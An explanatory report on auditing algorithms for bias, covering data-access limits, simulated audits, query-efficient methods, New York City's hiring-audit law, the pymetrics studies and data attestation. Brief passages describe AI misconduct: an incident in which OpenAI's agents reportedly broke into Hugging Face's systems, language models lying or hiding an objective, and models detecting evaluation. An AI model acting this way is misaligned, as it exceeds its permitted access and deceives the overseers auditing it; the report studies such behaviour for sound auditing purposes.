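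Companies also have a less respectable reason to limit access, since an audit might reveal flaws that lead to bad publicity or lawsuits. If no law requires them to cooperate, they can set the terms. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to investigate seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. This was a security investigation, but a lender could impose similar limits on a bias auditor.

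### Totals, reduced records and synthetic people

A company that agrees to share data may first summarise, trim or disguise it. Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits to measure how much this harms the results. They built one model to predict whether people released on parole in Georgia would reoffend within three years, using about 25,800 records, and another to predict whether low-income people in New York State had public health insurance, using about 221,700 records. They trained each model on 70% of its records, kept the rest for the audit, and repeated this with 100 random splits.

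For the parole model, the researchers measured the difference in how often it predicted that Black and White people would reoffend. For the insurance model, they measured the difference in error rates, averaging the gaps in true and false positive rates. Both models had fairly small racial disparities, so the researchers also made a version of each with a large disparity by assigning 95% of the people with a positive prediction to the disadvantaged group.

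The simulated auditors had one of three kinds of access:

- **Totals only.** For each group, the company reports how many predictions of each kind were right and wrong.
- **Records and the model's predictions.** The auditor has a row for each person, with their group and true outcome, and either receives the predictions or gets them by querying the model.
- **Records without the model.** The auditor knows the type of model and its settings, trains a copy on most of the records, and audits the copy on the rest.

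The researchers used the complete audit data to calculate a 95% range for each disparity, then checked how often an audit with worse data produced an estimate within that range. The table shows the results for the versions with large disparities.

| What the auditor received | Insurance, real model | Insurance, copy | Parole, real model | Parole, copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Totals with moderate privacy noise | 100% | – | 100% | – |
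| A random 30% of the records | 64% | 70% | 65% | 68% |
| Records without the least important feature | 51% | under 1% | 12% | under 1% |
| Records with 5% of key values missing for the disadvantaged group | 5% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Synthetic records | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

An auditor's estimate can fall outside the range and still support the right conclusion. An auditor who reports a 35-point gap when the real one is 40 points has still found the disparity. Zaccour and colleagues found that with complete records and a reasonable sample, an auditor was very unlikely to misread the result. Small samples were more likely to mislead when the disparity was small. With a true gap of 7 points, over 10% of samples of 1,000 people and 25% of samples of 500 would have led an auditor to identify the wrong group as disadvantaged.

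Working from a copy was about as reliable as using the real model if the auditor had enough complete records, but training the copy uses up most of those records. In the parole case, the auditor would have needed about 160% more data to make up for this. The simulated auditors also knew the model's exact settings, which outsiders seldom do. When the French non-profit La Quadrature du Net examined the family allowance fund's fraud model in 2023, it could not query the original, so it had to rebuild the model and tested the copy on invented people.

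#### Why totals did better

It may seem odd that a few totals gave better answers than thousands of individual records. The reason is that the company calculates the totals from complete records and the model's real predictions. If it removes a feature from the records before sharing them, an auditor who runs them through the model gets different predictions from those that the real people got. (If the file already contains the real predictions, removing a feature does no harm to this calculation.)

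The company can protect people's privacy by adding random noise to each total, a technique called differential privacy. In the version that Zaccour and colleagues tested, the average size of the noise is

average change in each total = 1 / ε

where ε is the "privacy budget", a number that the company chooses. A smaller ε gives more privacy. Suppose the student lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants from one group and 420 of 1,000 from the other. With ε at 0.5, the noise changes each total by two people on average, and the impact ratio stays at about 0.70. With ε at 0.05, the average change is 20 people. If the noise happens to turn 600 into 580 and 420 into 440, the ratio becomes 0.76. For a group with only 50 applicants, noise of that size would make the total useless.

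In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights investigated the tax authority's fraud-detection algorithm for childcare allowances using only totals, and its analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government. But an auditor who has only totals must trust the company's counting, can't examine a group that the company didn't count, and can't find out why a disparity exists. Zaccour and colleagues therefore want companies to publish noisy totals routinely and also give auditors individual records.

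#### Why synthetic records hid the disparity

Synthetic records are records that a program generates to resemble real ones. Companies like them because they describe no actual person. Zaccour and colleagues tried four generators, and all of them led auditors to underestimate the disparity. Audits using PrivBayes data found roughly equal treatment whether the real disparity was small or large. Audits using data from the other three generators detected only part of the disparity.

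To preserve a disparity, a generator has to reproduce the relationship between group membership and the features that drive the model's predictions. Matching each column separately isn't enough. At the student lender, each group makes up half the applicants, and 51% of all applicants are approved. A generator could match both figures but lose the link between group and approval, so that about 51% of each synthetic group is approved and the impact ratio is close to 1. Generators also tend to leave out records of unusual people, who are more likely to come from minorities.

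The large disparities in this experiment were artificial, and natural ones might be easier for a generator to copy. However, the synthetic records also did badly on the original models, where at most 8% of the answers fell within the range.

Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits*, advise taking a disparity seriously even if the auditor found it in imperfect data, because incomplete data are more likely to hide a disparity than to exaggerate one. This is a sensible general rule, but in their experiments the audit overstated the disparity when the model treated the groups about equally and values were missing only for the disadvantaged group. An auditor should therefore count the missing values in each group before relying on the rule.

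### Whether queries can replace access

Debates about access usually leave out how many queries an auditor can make and how much computing power they have. Goyal and colleagues varied access, queries and computing power together to find out whether more of one could make up for less of another.

To study bias, the researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on invented data, each with five inputs, one of which was group membership. During training they rewarded or penalised unequal treatment by different amounts, which gave the classifiers a wide range of gaps in approval rates between groups. They then trained another neural network, called the probe, to act as the auditor. It estimated the gap from between 4 and 100 queries and the classifier's responses. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only yes-or-no answers. At higher levels it also received the score behind each answer,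 then the classifier's internal layers, starting with the one nearest the output. The researchers measured the auditor's computing power by the size of the probe.

The researchers repeated the exercise with two other tasks. The first used another 1,500 small classifiers. A dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the classifier's response to a different input, and the researchers used the probe to detect the false answers. In the second, they used the probe to detect when a language model was lying about whether a statement was true, testing four existing models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy on these two tasks as AUC, where 50% is equivalent to guessing.

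| | Estimating the gap | Spotting false answers | Spotting lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| More access | Cut the error by 1 to 3 percentage points | Raised AUC from 50% to about 69% on average | First internal layer added 13 points, later ones 1 point or less |
| More queries | Cut the error by 4 to 10 points with larger probes | Helped up to about 100 queries | Added 17 points without internal layers, 6 with them |
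| More computing power | Cut the error by 2 to 10 points | Rarely helped | Added at most 3.5 points |

Extra access did little to improve estimates of a gap because the gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which the auditor can already see. The main source of error is having too few outputs. An auditor who simply counts approvals in 50 queries per group is typically off by about 8 percentage points, and needs four times as many queries to halve the error. With 100 queries and a large probe, yes-or-no answers alone gave a good estimate.

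The probe could not detect false answers from yes-or-no outputs, however many queries it received. "No" is a plausible reply to almost any application, so an auditor can't tell from the answer whether it was produced for a different one. The model's internal layers contain traces of the input, which the auditor can compare with the application they sent.

These results also depend on how carefully the developer cheats. Goyal and colleagues had the developer choose a similar input that got the opposite answer with about the same confidence. In an earlier version, the developer used the nearest input with the opposite answer. Such inputs have scores close to the cutoff, which revealed the fraud almost every time.

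For lies, more conversations and access to internal layers could partly replace each other. With 3,000 conversations but no internal layers, the probes averaged 90% across the four language models. With 100 conversations and one internal layer, they averaged 92%, so adding one layer helped slightly more than using 30 times as many conversations. With 3,000 conversations and one layer, they reached 98%. For Mistral, unlike the other three models, more conversations could make up for the missing layers.

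Goyal and colleagues suggest that companies and auditors could negotiate over these resources. A lender that won't reveal its model's internals might offer more queries instead. That would be a good trade for measuring an approval gap, but a bad one if the auditor suspects the lender of faking its answers.

#### What the simulations leave out

The probe learned to estimate gaps from 1,155 classifiers whose gaps the researchers already knew, whereas a real auditor has one model and doesn't know its gap. The researchers chose this setup to measure general trends under controlled conditions, so the percentages are not predictions for a bank's credit model with hundreds of features. Many of the comparisons also use the best of 64 runs, which makes the probe look better than it typically is. A better method might get more information from the same access, though.

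The lie detectors were trained on models that researchers had instructed to deceive. With full access and the most data, they averaged 99% on that kind of lie, but they averaged 67% on other kinds, such as a model denying that it knew the answer to a harmful question. More training examples often lowered the scores on these other kinds, probably because the probe became too specialised. An auditor's tool that works on known cases of bias could similarly fail on a new kind.

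The experiments did not test access to training data, but an earlier contest included it. In a 2025 "auditing game", which Samuel Marks and colleagues describe in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, teams had to discover an objective hidden in a language model. According to Goyal and colleagues, the objective was found with access to the model's weights and training data, while a team that could only query the model failed to find it.

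The game supports Casper and colleagues' view that queries are a poor way to find a problem nobody has described. It is less useful for deciding what access to demand from a lender. It involved only one model and a handful of teams, and the successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. The team limited to queries also had a harder task than most bias auditors, who know in advance that they should compare men with women or Black applicants with White ones.

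### Getting more from each query

Queries can be expensive, and companies often limit how many an outsider may make. Two methods published in 2026 aim to use fewer.

Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, choose each batch of queries according to what the previous ones revealed. They measure bias as the difference between two groups in how well a model ranks texts, for instance whether it scores hateful comments above harmless ones. The method works as follows:

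1. The auditor queries the model on a small starting set of texts and records its scores.
2. The auditor trains two stand-in models that both roughly reproduce those scores. One has the largest gap between the groups that the scores allow, the other the smallest.
3. The auditor finds the texts on which the stand-ins disagree most, and queries the real model on those.
4. The auditor retrains the stand-ins and repeats the process until the largest and smallest possible gaps are close together, then reports the midpoint.

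The method skips texts on which the stand-ins agree, because the auditor would learn little from querying them. The table compares the average number of queries needed to get within a given distance of the true gap using this method and using stratified sampling, which draws texts at random from each group.

| Model audited | Allowed error | New method | Stratified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech detector that the researchers had made biased | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
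| Same | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, guessing people's occupations from biographies | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| Same | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The headline saving of 41 times fewer queries comes from the model that the researchers deliberately biased by flipping labels on comments about marginalised groups. The commercial model needed about five times fewer queries at the stricter setting and less than a third fewer at the looser one. The real gaps in that model were only about 0.02 to 0.045, so an error of 0.02 could be as large as the gap itself.

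The method also requires about 50,000 texts with correct labels and group membership, and the model has to return scores, not just decisions. The stand-ins must be flexible enough to imitate the real model, or the true gap may lie outside the range they give. Training them takes computing power, so the auditor is partly replacing queries with computation, the kind of trade-off that Goyal and colleagues studied.

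#### Stopping early

Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, save queries by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. After each query, the auditor calculates

Λ = log (L₁ / L₀)

where L₁ is the probability of the results so far under the best-fitting pair of approval rates that breaks the rule, and L₀ is the same for the best-fitting pair that obeys it. If Λ rises above an upper limit, the auditor reports a violation. If it falls below a lower limit, the auditor reports compliance. Otherwise the auditor sends another query, until the budget runs out.

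Suppose the law allows a gap of up to 10 percentage points between two groups' approval rates, and a lender has approved 60 of 100 applications from one group and 42 of 100 from the other. The underlying approval rates that best fit these results are 60% and 42%, which would break the rule. The best-fitting rates that obey it are about 56% and 46%. The results are only 1.9 times as probable under the first pair as under the second, so the auditor should continue. If the lender had approved the same percentages of 1,000 applications per group, the ratio would be about 670, and the auditor could stop.

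An audit of a lender with a huge gap would reach the limit quickly. If the gap is close to the tolerated 10 points, the audit might never reach it, and Pitsiorlas and colleagues report that such audits often ended without a conclusion. A regulator would need to decide beforehand how to treat an inconclusive audit, which again depends on who bears the burden of proof.

Audits of only the people who deserve approval, such as applicants who would repay, took more queries than audits of everyone, partly because there are fewer such people to test. Seeing scores sometimes shortened an audit considerably, but the audit then compared average scores instead of approval rates. If every applicant in one group scores 0.51 and every applicant in the other scores 0.49, the averages are almost equal, but a cutoff of 0.50 approves everyone in the first group and no one in the second.

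The stopping limits don't exactly guarantee error rates, because the formula treats each result as independent, while the auditor is working through a fixed pool of cases. The findings apply to that pool. If it doesn't resemble the lender's real applicants, stopping early saves time but still gives the auditor the wrong answer about them.

### Checking that the tested model is the one in use

All tests that rely on queries assume that the model answering the auditor is the one that makes decisions about real people. This assumption might be wrong by accident, for instance if a company updates the live model but not the test version. A company might also mislead auditors on purpose by giving them a fairer model or changing some of the answers.

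The most direct check is to resubmit applications that the company has already decided and compare the answers. Applicants can supply their own applications and results, so the auditor doesn't have to rely on the company's files. To raise its impact ratio from 0.70 to 0.80, the student lender would have to approve 48% of group B in the test instead of 42%, changing the answer for six applicants in every 100. An auditor who resubmitted 50 randomly chosen applications from group B would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one changed answer. This check works with yes-or-no answers, unlike the probes used to detect false answers without a record of the true ones.

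Auditors can also send queries through the same website or service that customers use, without announcing the test. Cen and Alur describe "sock puppet" audits, in which researchers write programs that pose as ordinary users. Unannounced testing makes it harder for a company to single out the auditor, though Zaccour and colleagues warn that companies have threatened outside auditors with legal action. Goyal and colleagues cite evidence that language models can often detect when they are being evaluated, so test cases for these models should also look like real ones.

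If the company shows the model's internal layers, the auditor can check that they are consistent with the input and lead to the reported answer. Faking several consistent layers is harder than changing a "no" to a "yes". An auditor with the full weights can run the model independently and compare its answers with the live system's.

A mismatch can occur without cheating if a loan officer overrode the model, the lender moved its cutoff after the original decision, or a language model gave different answers to the same question. The auditor should submit each application several times and ask for a log that records the model version, the score and any override for every decision. If the lender kept no such log, the auditor may be unable to tell whether the lender cheated.

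## What hiring audits missed when companies supplied the figures

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to publish bias audits of their hiring software. The audited companies supply most of the figures, and researchers have collected enough of the results to check how informative they are.

### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* regulates "automated employment decision tools", which score or select people for jobs and promotions. An employer must have the tool audited every year, post a summary of the audit on its website, and tell applicants about the tool.

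For a tool that selects people, the auditor reports selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor counts everyone above the median score as selected. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, call this method unrealistic because employers set their own cutoffs. If 500 men and 500 women apply, and half of each group score above the median, the published impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 100, 60 men and 40 women, the ratio at that cutoff is 0.67.

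The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 complies by publishing that figure, although other discrimination laws still apply. The audit need not cover age, disability or pregnancy, and the auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

The law also doesn't require auditors to examine training data, labels or features, and most couldn't do so anyway. Employers usually lease these tools, and *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) notes that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the vendor's training data. The law places duties on employers but not on vendors. An audit that fully complies with it can therefore report whether a tool's decisions differ by group, but not why.

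### What the published audits contained

Gerchick and five co-authors, including a colleague at the American Civil Liberties Union, spent over a year looking for every audit published under the law. By November 2024 they had found 44 reports covering 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one type of job as one audit. The city keeps no central collection, and some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address.

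About 75% of the reports used records of real applicants. Another 16% used "test data", which the law permits when there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit, and the researchers couldn't identify the source of the rest. One auditor had produced the scores with a random number generator. Random scores come out about equal for every group no matter how the real tool behaves, so that audit could not have detected a biased tool.

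Even when an audit uses real records, they may not come from the employer that published it. The law lets an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool, including data on different jobs. Gerchick and colleagues found what appeared to be the same underlying results in reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, all of which used tools from the vendor HireVue. Pooling may be an innocent explanation, but an applicant to one of these companies couldn't tell how much of the data described that company's own hiring.

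In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, always in a comparison that involved race. An audit can report more than 20 ratios, some for tiny groups, so a single low one may be due to chance. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest group's rate, as the law instructs. Some auditors had divided by a different group's rate.

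### How missing records can reverse a result

In 83% of the audits, some applicants had no recorded race or sex, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered the rest. The law requires the auditor to report how many there are but excludes them from the impact ratio.

To find out how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest selection rates that a group could have had:

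s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

where n is the number of applicants known to belong to the group, s is the number of those whom the tool selected, and x is the number of applicants with no recorded group. The lower limit assumes that all the unrecorded applicants belong to this group and that the tool rejected every one of them. The upper limit assumes that it selected them all.

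Suppose the tool in an audit selected 500 of 1,000 White applicants and 180 of 400 Black applicants. The published impact ratio is 0.90. Another 600 applicants did not give their race.

| Assumption about the 600 | White selection rate | Black selection rate | Black rate divided by White rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the published audit | 50% | 45% | 0.90 |
| All Black, all rejected | 50% | 18% | 0.36 |
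| All Black, all selected | 50% | 78% | 1.56 |
| 400 White, half selected; 200 Black, a fifth selected | 50% | 37% | 0.73 |

The second and third rows are the limits from the formula, and both are very unlikely. But the tool can fail the four-fifths rule under much less extreme assumptions. If 51 of the 600 unrecorded applicants were Black applicants whom the tool rejected, and the White selection rate stayed at 50%, the ratio would fall just below 0.8. The tool also fails in the last row, where most of the unrecorded applicants are White.

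Among audits that disclosed the number of unrecorded applicants, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 at the lower limit. If the unrecorded applicants had the same mix of groups as the recorded ones, the figure would be 28%. Gerchick and colleagues doubt the mix was the same, but nobody has the data to check. Neither percentage estimates how many tools were actually below 0.8.

An auditor could narrow the range with little extra work by reporting how many of the unrecorded applicants the tool selected, which the law doesn't require. If the tool selected 240 of the 600 in the example, both extremes would be ruled out, since it can't have rejected or selected them all. The last row, where the tool selects 200 of the 400 White applicants and 40 of the 200 Black ones, would still be possible.

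### Employers that published nothing

Most employers have published no audit. In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes each. The students, with some follow-up by the researchers, found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

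The researchers could not establish that the other 95% were breaking the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use the same software and only one might need an audit, depending on how they describe their procedures. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer broke the law or was never subject to it. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

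The published audits may also be the more favourable ones. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in this early collection were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. In a companion study, auditors said many, if not most, tools on the market violate that rule. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8, though possibly because it had stopped using the tool.

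Withholding a bad result can make financial sense for an employer. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single continuing violation costs at most $547,500 a year. Publishing a ratio of 0.6 could help plaintiffs in a federal lawsuit, which would be much more expensive than the fines. Wright and colleagues can't prove that employers reason this way, but an employer's lawyer could easily give that advice.

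### Enforcement by the city

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. This works badly when applicants don't know that software rejected them. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found enforcement "ineffective", with faulty handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews.

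RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a post on a compliance website, reports that the department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance. These may not all be violations, because the state auditors had the same difficulty as the students in deciding which tools the law covers. Even so, the difference suggests that the department was missing problems that other officials could find.

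The department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a post for DCI Consulting Group, which conducts many of these bias audits. The department has since become more aggressive overall. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, attributes this to more money and staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously worked at the Federal Trade Commission. This change concerns the department's work as a whole and is not evidence that it has fined anyone over a missing bias audit. In 2025 Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law.

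New York City's *Local Law 25 of 2026* also requires a study of how algorithmic tools, including those used for employment decisions, affect employees. Amendments to Illinois's Human Rights Act, in force since January, require employers to give notice of AI use and prohibit using AI to discriminate in employment decisions (Cunningham and Witt, 2026).

### One vendor, examined three times

The hiring-software vendor pymetrics has allowed more outside scrutiny than most. Researchers have examined its models three times using data or access it provided, and reached different conclusions because they looked at different things.

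Applicants to pymetrics' clients play 12 or 16 online games that measure traits such as processing speed, altruism and willingness to take risks. A model turns the results into a score between 0 and 1 for the job. Pymetrics normally treats scores above 0.5 as a recommendation, though some clients use finer categories. Clients receive an average of 2,404 applications per position, so an applicant without a recommendation is unlikely to reach a human reviewer.

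#### Pooled results and a look at the models

The company's own researchers, Kassir and colleagues (2023), compared selection rates across all applications combined. Bommasani and colleagues report that Kassir's team found no difference large enough to prompt scrutiny under US employment law.

Christo Wilson and colleagues inspected seven pymetrics models for *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), a study the company paid for. They confirmed that pymetrics had constrained the models during training to avoid adverse impact. Two of the eight authors, Lewis Baker and Frida Polli, also wrote the company's pooled analysis. Their involvement doesn't make the finding wrong, and insiders can explain how a system works. But the study examined the models before use, so it did not measure what happened to real applicants.

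A model can pass a fairness check in development and still fail in use. Suppose a developer adjusts a model until it selects 50% of Black and 50% of White players in a test group. The applicants for a job may be older, live in another country or differ from the test group in other ways that affect how they play. The same model could then select 35% of Black applicants and 50% of White applicants.

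#### One position at a time

Bommasani and colleagues obtained data on 4,197,168 applications that about 3.4 million people submitted for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. When they pooled all the positions, they found no ratio below 0.8, as the company had. The model recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. They then calculated the ratios separately for each position, which is how US guidelines define adverse impact.

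A small example shows why this can change the answer.

| | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Black rate divided by White rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst job | 400 of 800 (50%) | 70 of 200 (35%) | 0.70 |
| Warehouse job | 140 of 200 (70%) | 560 of 800 (70%) | 1.00 |
| Both together | 540 of 1,000 (54%) | 630 of 1,000 (63%) | 1.17 |

Black applicants for the analyst job are selected at a much lower rate than White applicants, yet the software appears to favour Black applicants in the pooled figures. This happens because most Black applicants applied for the warehouse job, where the software selects a larger share of applicants of both races. Pooling can also create a gap that exists in no single job, if one group mostly applies for the jobs with the lowest selection rates.

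In the real data, Bommasani and colleagues counted a position as having adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. Across hundreds of tests, some gaps will look significant by chance, so they applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, a stricter standard that aims to keep false alarms to about 5% of the positions flagged.

| Group | Pooled rate divided by White rate | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction |
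|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.90 | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Asian | 0.91 | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Hispanic | 0.97 | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 1.00 | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

The 82 positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. If the software had recommended Black applicants to those positions at the same rate as the most selected group, it would have recommended 11,513 more of them. The shortfall for Asian applicants was larger, at 29,320, because many more of them applied. Far fewer positions showed adverse impact by sex alone, with 17 flagged for women and one for men.

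An audit under New York's rules would not have revealed this. The rules let a vendor give an auditor historical data from many employers, and the city's worked example appears to combine it all. An audit of pymetrics that combined the data this way would have reported the 0.90.

Bommasani and colleagues also found that applicants were rejected for every position they tried for more often than they would have been if the decisions were independent. Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% received no recommendation for any of them. That is only about 20 people, but the pattern held for every number of applications. The vendor reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, so an unlucky set of results can count against someone at several employers. No impact ratio measures this, whether by position or pooled, and a bias audit would miss it if it happened equally often in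 every racial group, as it could.

#### What the third study leaves open

About 60% of the applicants had no recorded race, so this study has the same weakness as the New York audits. Partly because some clients did not let pymetrics collect this information, fewer than half of the positions could be tested for adverse impact on Black applicants. The researchers did not guess race because they had no names.

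They expect that they undercounted the positions with adverse impact because they could not test positions with too little data. That is reasonable for the total number, but the percentage is less certain, because adverse impact might have been more or less common in the untested positions than in the tested ones. Within a tested position, the unrecorded applicants could also raise or lower the ratio, as in the earlier example.

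Adverse impact does not prove illegal discrimination. The researchers had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job, so they could not judge whether the recommendations were valid. They also did not know what employers did with the recommendations, or whether pymetrics could have built a model that served employers equally well with less disparity.

A contract protected the independence of Bommasani and colleagues. The company had 30 days to review the paper and could remove confidential information, but it could not block publication. The researchers worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing data, and suggest that legislators consider requiring researcher access. Their worry seems justified, because a vendor that refuses to share data will never appear in a study like this one.

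### Whether the training examples caused the gaps

Pymetrics's choice of training data is an obvious possible source of bias. For each client, it trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role, chosen by the client (the positive examples), from random profiles in its own database (the negative examples).

The label therefore recorded whether someone currently worked for the client, not how well they did the job. The random profiles did not come from people who had tried the job and failed, and some of those people might have been excellent at it. A model trained on these labels learns how the client's staff play the games differently from everyone else. If 48 of a bank's 50 chosen employees are White, and White and Black players tend to play some of the games differently for reasons unrelated to the job, the model could learn to favour the way White players play.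 The games would then act as proxies for race, even though race is not one of the model's inputs.

This is a plausible account, and the study doesn't show that it is true. Bommasani and colleagues had the applicants' game results, scores and recommendations, but no view of how the company developed its models. They report nothing about the race of the employees in each training set. Several other causes would fit the same results:

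- The games might measure some groups less accurately than others, whichever employees the client chose.
- The company might have checked its models for fairness on people unlike the real applicants.
- The applicants for a given position might differ by race in traits that matter for the job.
- A cutoff other than 0.5 might produce a smaller gap, or a larger one.

The method of choosing examples also can't be the whole explanation, because the company used it for every client. After correction, about 89% of the positions tested for adverse impact on Black applicants were not flagged. The 82 flagged positions must have differed from the rest in some way. The difference could have been in the employees, the applicants or just how many people applied, since a gap is harder to confirm in a small sample.

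With the training sets, an auditor could check whether the flagged positions had fewer Black employees among their positive examples. A correlation would strengthen the suspicion but not confirm it, since companies with few Black employees may differ in other ways. A better test would be to retrain some of the flagged models on a more balanced set of employees, keeping everything else the same, and rescore the same applicants. This would resemble the hospital study, in which Obermeyer and colleagues changed only the label. Pymetrics could rerun old applications easily because its models are deterministic and it stores the game results. It has already scored a sample of about 1,000 applicants with 495 existing models for Bommasani and colleagues.

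### Barcelona's employment agency

An organisation that uses hiring software may know little more about it than an outsider does. Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, uses the TalentClue platform to match job seekers with employers. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) reports an audit of about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. The author works for Eticas, the firm that conducted the audit.

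An analyst at the agency reads the employer's requirements, chooses search terms and filters, and runs a search on TalentClue. The platform returns a list of candidates, and the analyst picks a shortlist for the employer. The vendor did not tell the agency or the auditors how the platform matches and ranks candidates, what weight it gives each factor, or the results of any fairness tests.

Overall, women and men were hired at similar rates. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. Shortlisting rates for women and men were less equal when broken down by kind of job.

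| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

As at pymetrics, the overall figures looked reassuring but did not show differences between jobs. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates also shrank, from about 6.5 percentage points in men's favour in 2017 to less than 1.3 points in 2022. But overall rates roughly halved in the same period, which would shrink the gap in percentage points even if women's chances relative to men's stayed the same.

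The evidence has weaknesses that the small p-values don't reflect. One candidate can appear in many records, so the records are not independent. The data contain no qualifications or work experience, so the auditors could not compare women and men with similar backgrounds. Gender was missing from 24% of the records. The data also included no candidates aged 55 or over, an age group that makes up 15.6% of the city's workforce. Older candidates may have been excluded from the service, or only from the data file.

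Galdón-Clavell argues that an audit of the kind New York requires would have found this system non-discriminatory. That slightly overstates what such an audit does, since the law requires selection rates at the stage where the tool is used, not a judgment that the tool is fair. But the law would not have required the auditor to separate full-time from part-time jobs, so the auditor could easily have missed the gap.

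The audit could not establish what caused the disparities, because the candidates, the platform and the analysts could each have contributed. The auditors didn't know whether the platform had learned from past hiring decisions or only matched keywords. If it only matched keywords, there may have been no training data to inspect.

The agency could have recorded some of the missing evidence itself. TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but the agency kept no record of which filters or search terms they used. If an analyst searched only for men, the results would exclude women because of the filter, not because of the vendor's training data or matching method. Galdón-Clavell recommends that agencies record these choices and, before buying a system, insist on enough documentation and data for an independent assessment.

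## Whether a company can prove facts about data it does not disclose

Rotterdam refused to release its training records because they described real people on welfare, and outsiders saw some of them only by accident. Both sides might have been satisfied by an attestation, a technical proof that a stated fact about a model or its data is true, which a company can give without disclosing the data. For example, Pymetrics might prove that at least 20 of the 50 employees it used as positive examples for a job were women, without showing outsiders any game scores.

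Proving facts about data without disclosing the data could settle much of the dispute over access, because many of the companies' objections concern what an auditor might see or leak. It won't help with a company that fears what the proof would show. Such proofs might also ease a problem with the EU's new rules, which let a provider test its data by ethnicity but bar other parties from access to those data.

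A lender must prove two claims. The first is that a dataset has the stated property, say that 12% of its records describe members of group B. The second is that the lender trained the model it now uses to decide on applications on this dataset. Without the second proof, the lender could show the auditor a well-balanced dataset and train its model on a different one.

Most designs start with a commitment, the digital version of a sealed envelope. The lender combines its data with some random digits, runs the result through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string, and publishes the string. Nobody can work out the data from the string, and the lender can't feasibly find other data that produce the same string. Later proofs can refer to the committed data.

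### Attesting to a group's share

*Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (Duddu, Das and colleagues, 2023) combines a statistical test with a cryptographic one that requires much more computation. The statistical test is property inference with the company's cooperation. The company gives the verifier the model's weights but not the data. The verifier, who has similar data, trains shadow models on datasets with different group shares, then trains a classifier to recognise, from a model's first layer of weights, whether its training data had the required share.

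The researchers set the classifier to wrongly accept 5% of the models that didn't meet the requirement. The table shows how often it accepted models that met it, to within 10 percentage points. One set of models predicted income from census records, and the other estimated age from X-rays of hands.

| Required share of women or girls | Census models accepted | X-ray models accepted |
|---|---|---|
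| 20% | 70% | 96% |
| 30% | 23% | 99% |
| 40% | 12% | 87% |
| 50% | 13% | 53% |
| 60% | 15% | 39% |
| 70% | 12% | 98% |
| 80% | 59% | 95% |

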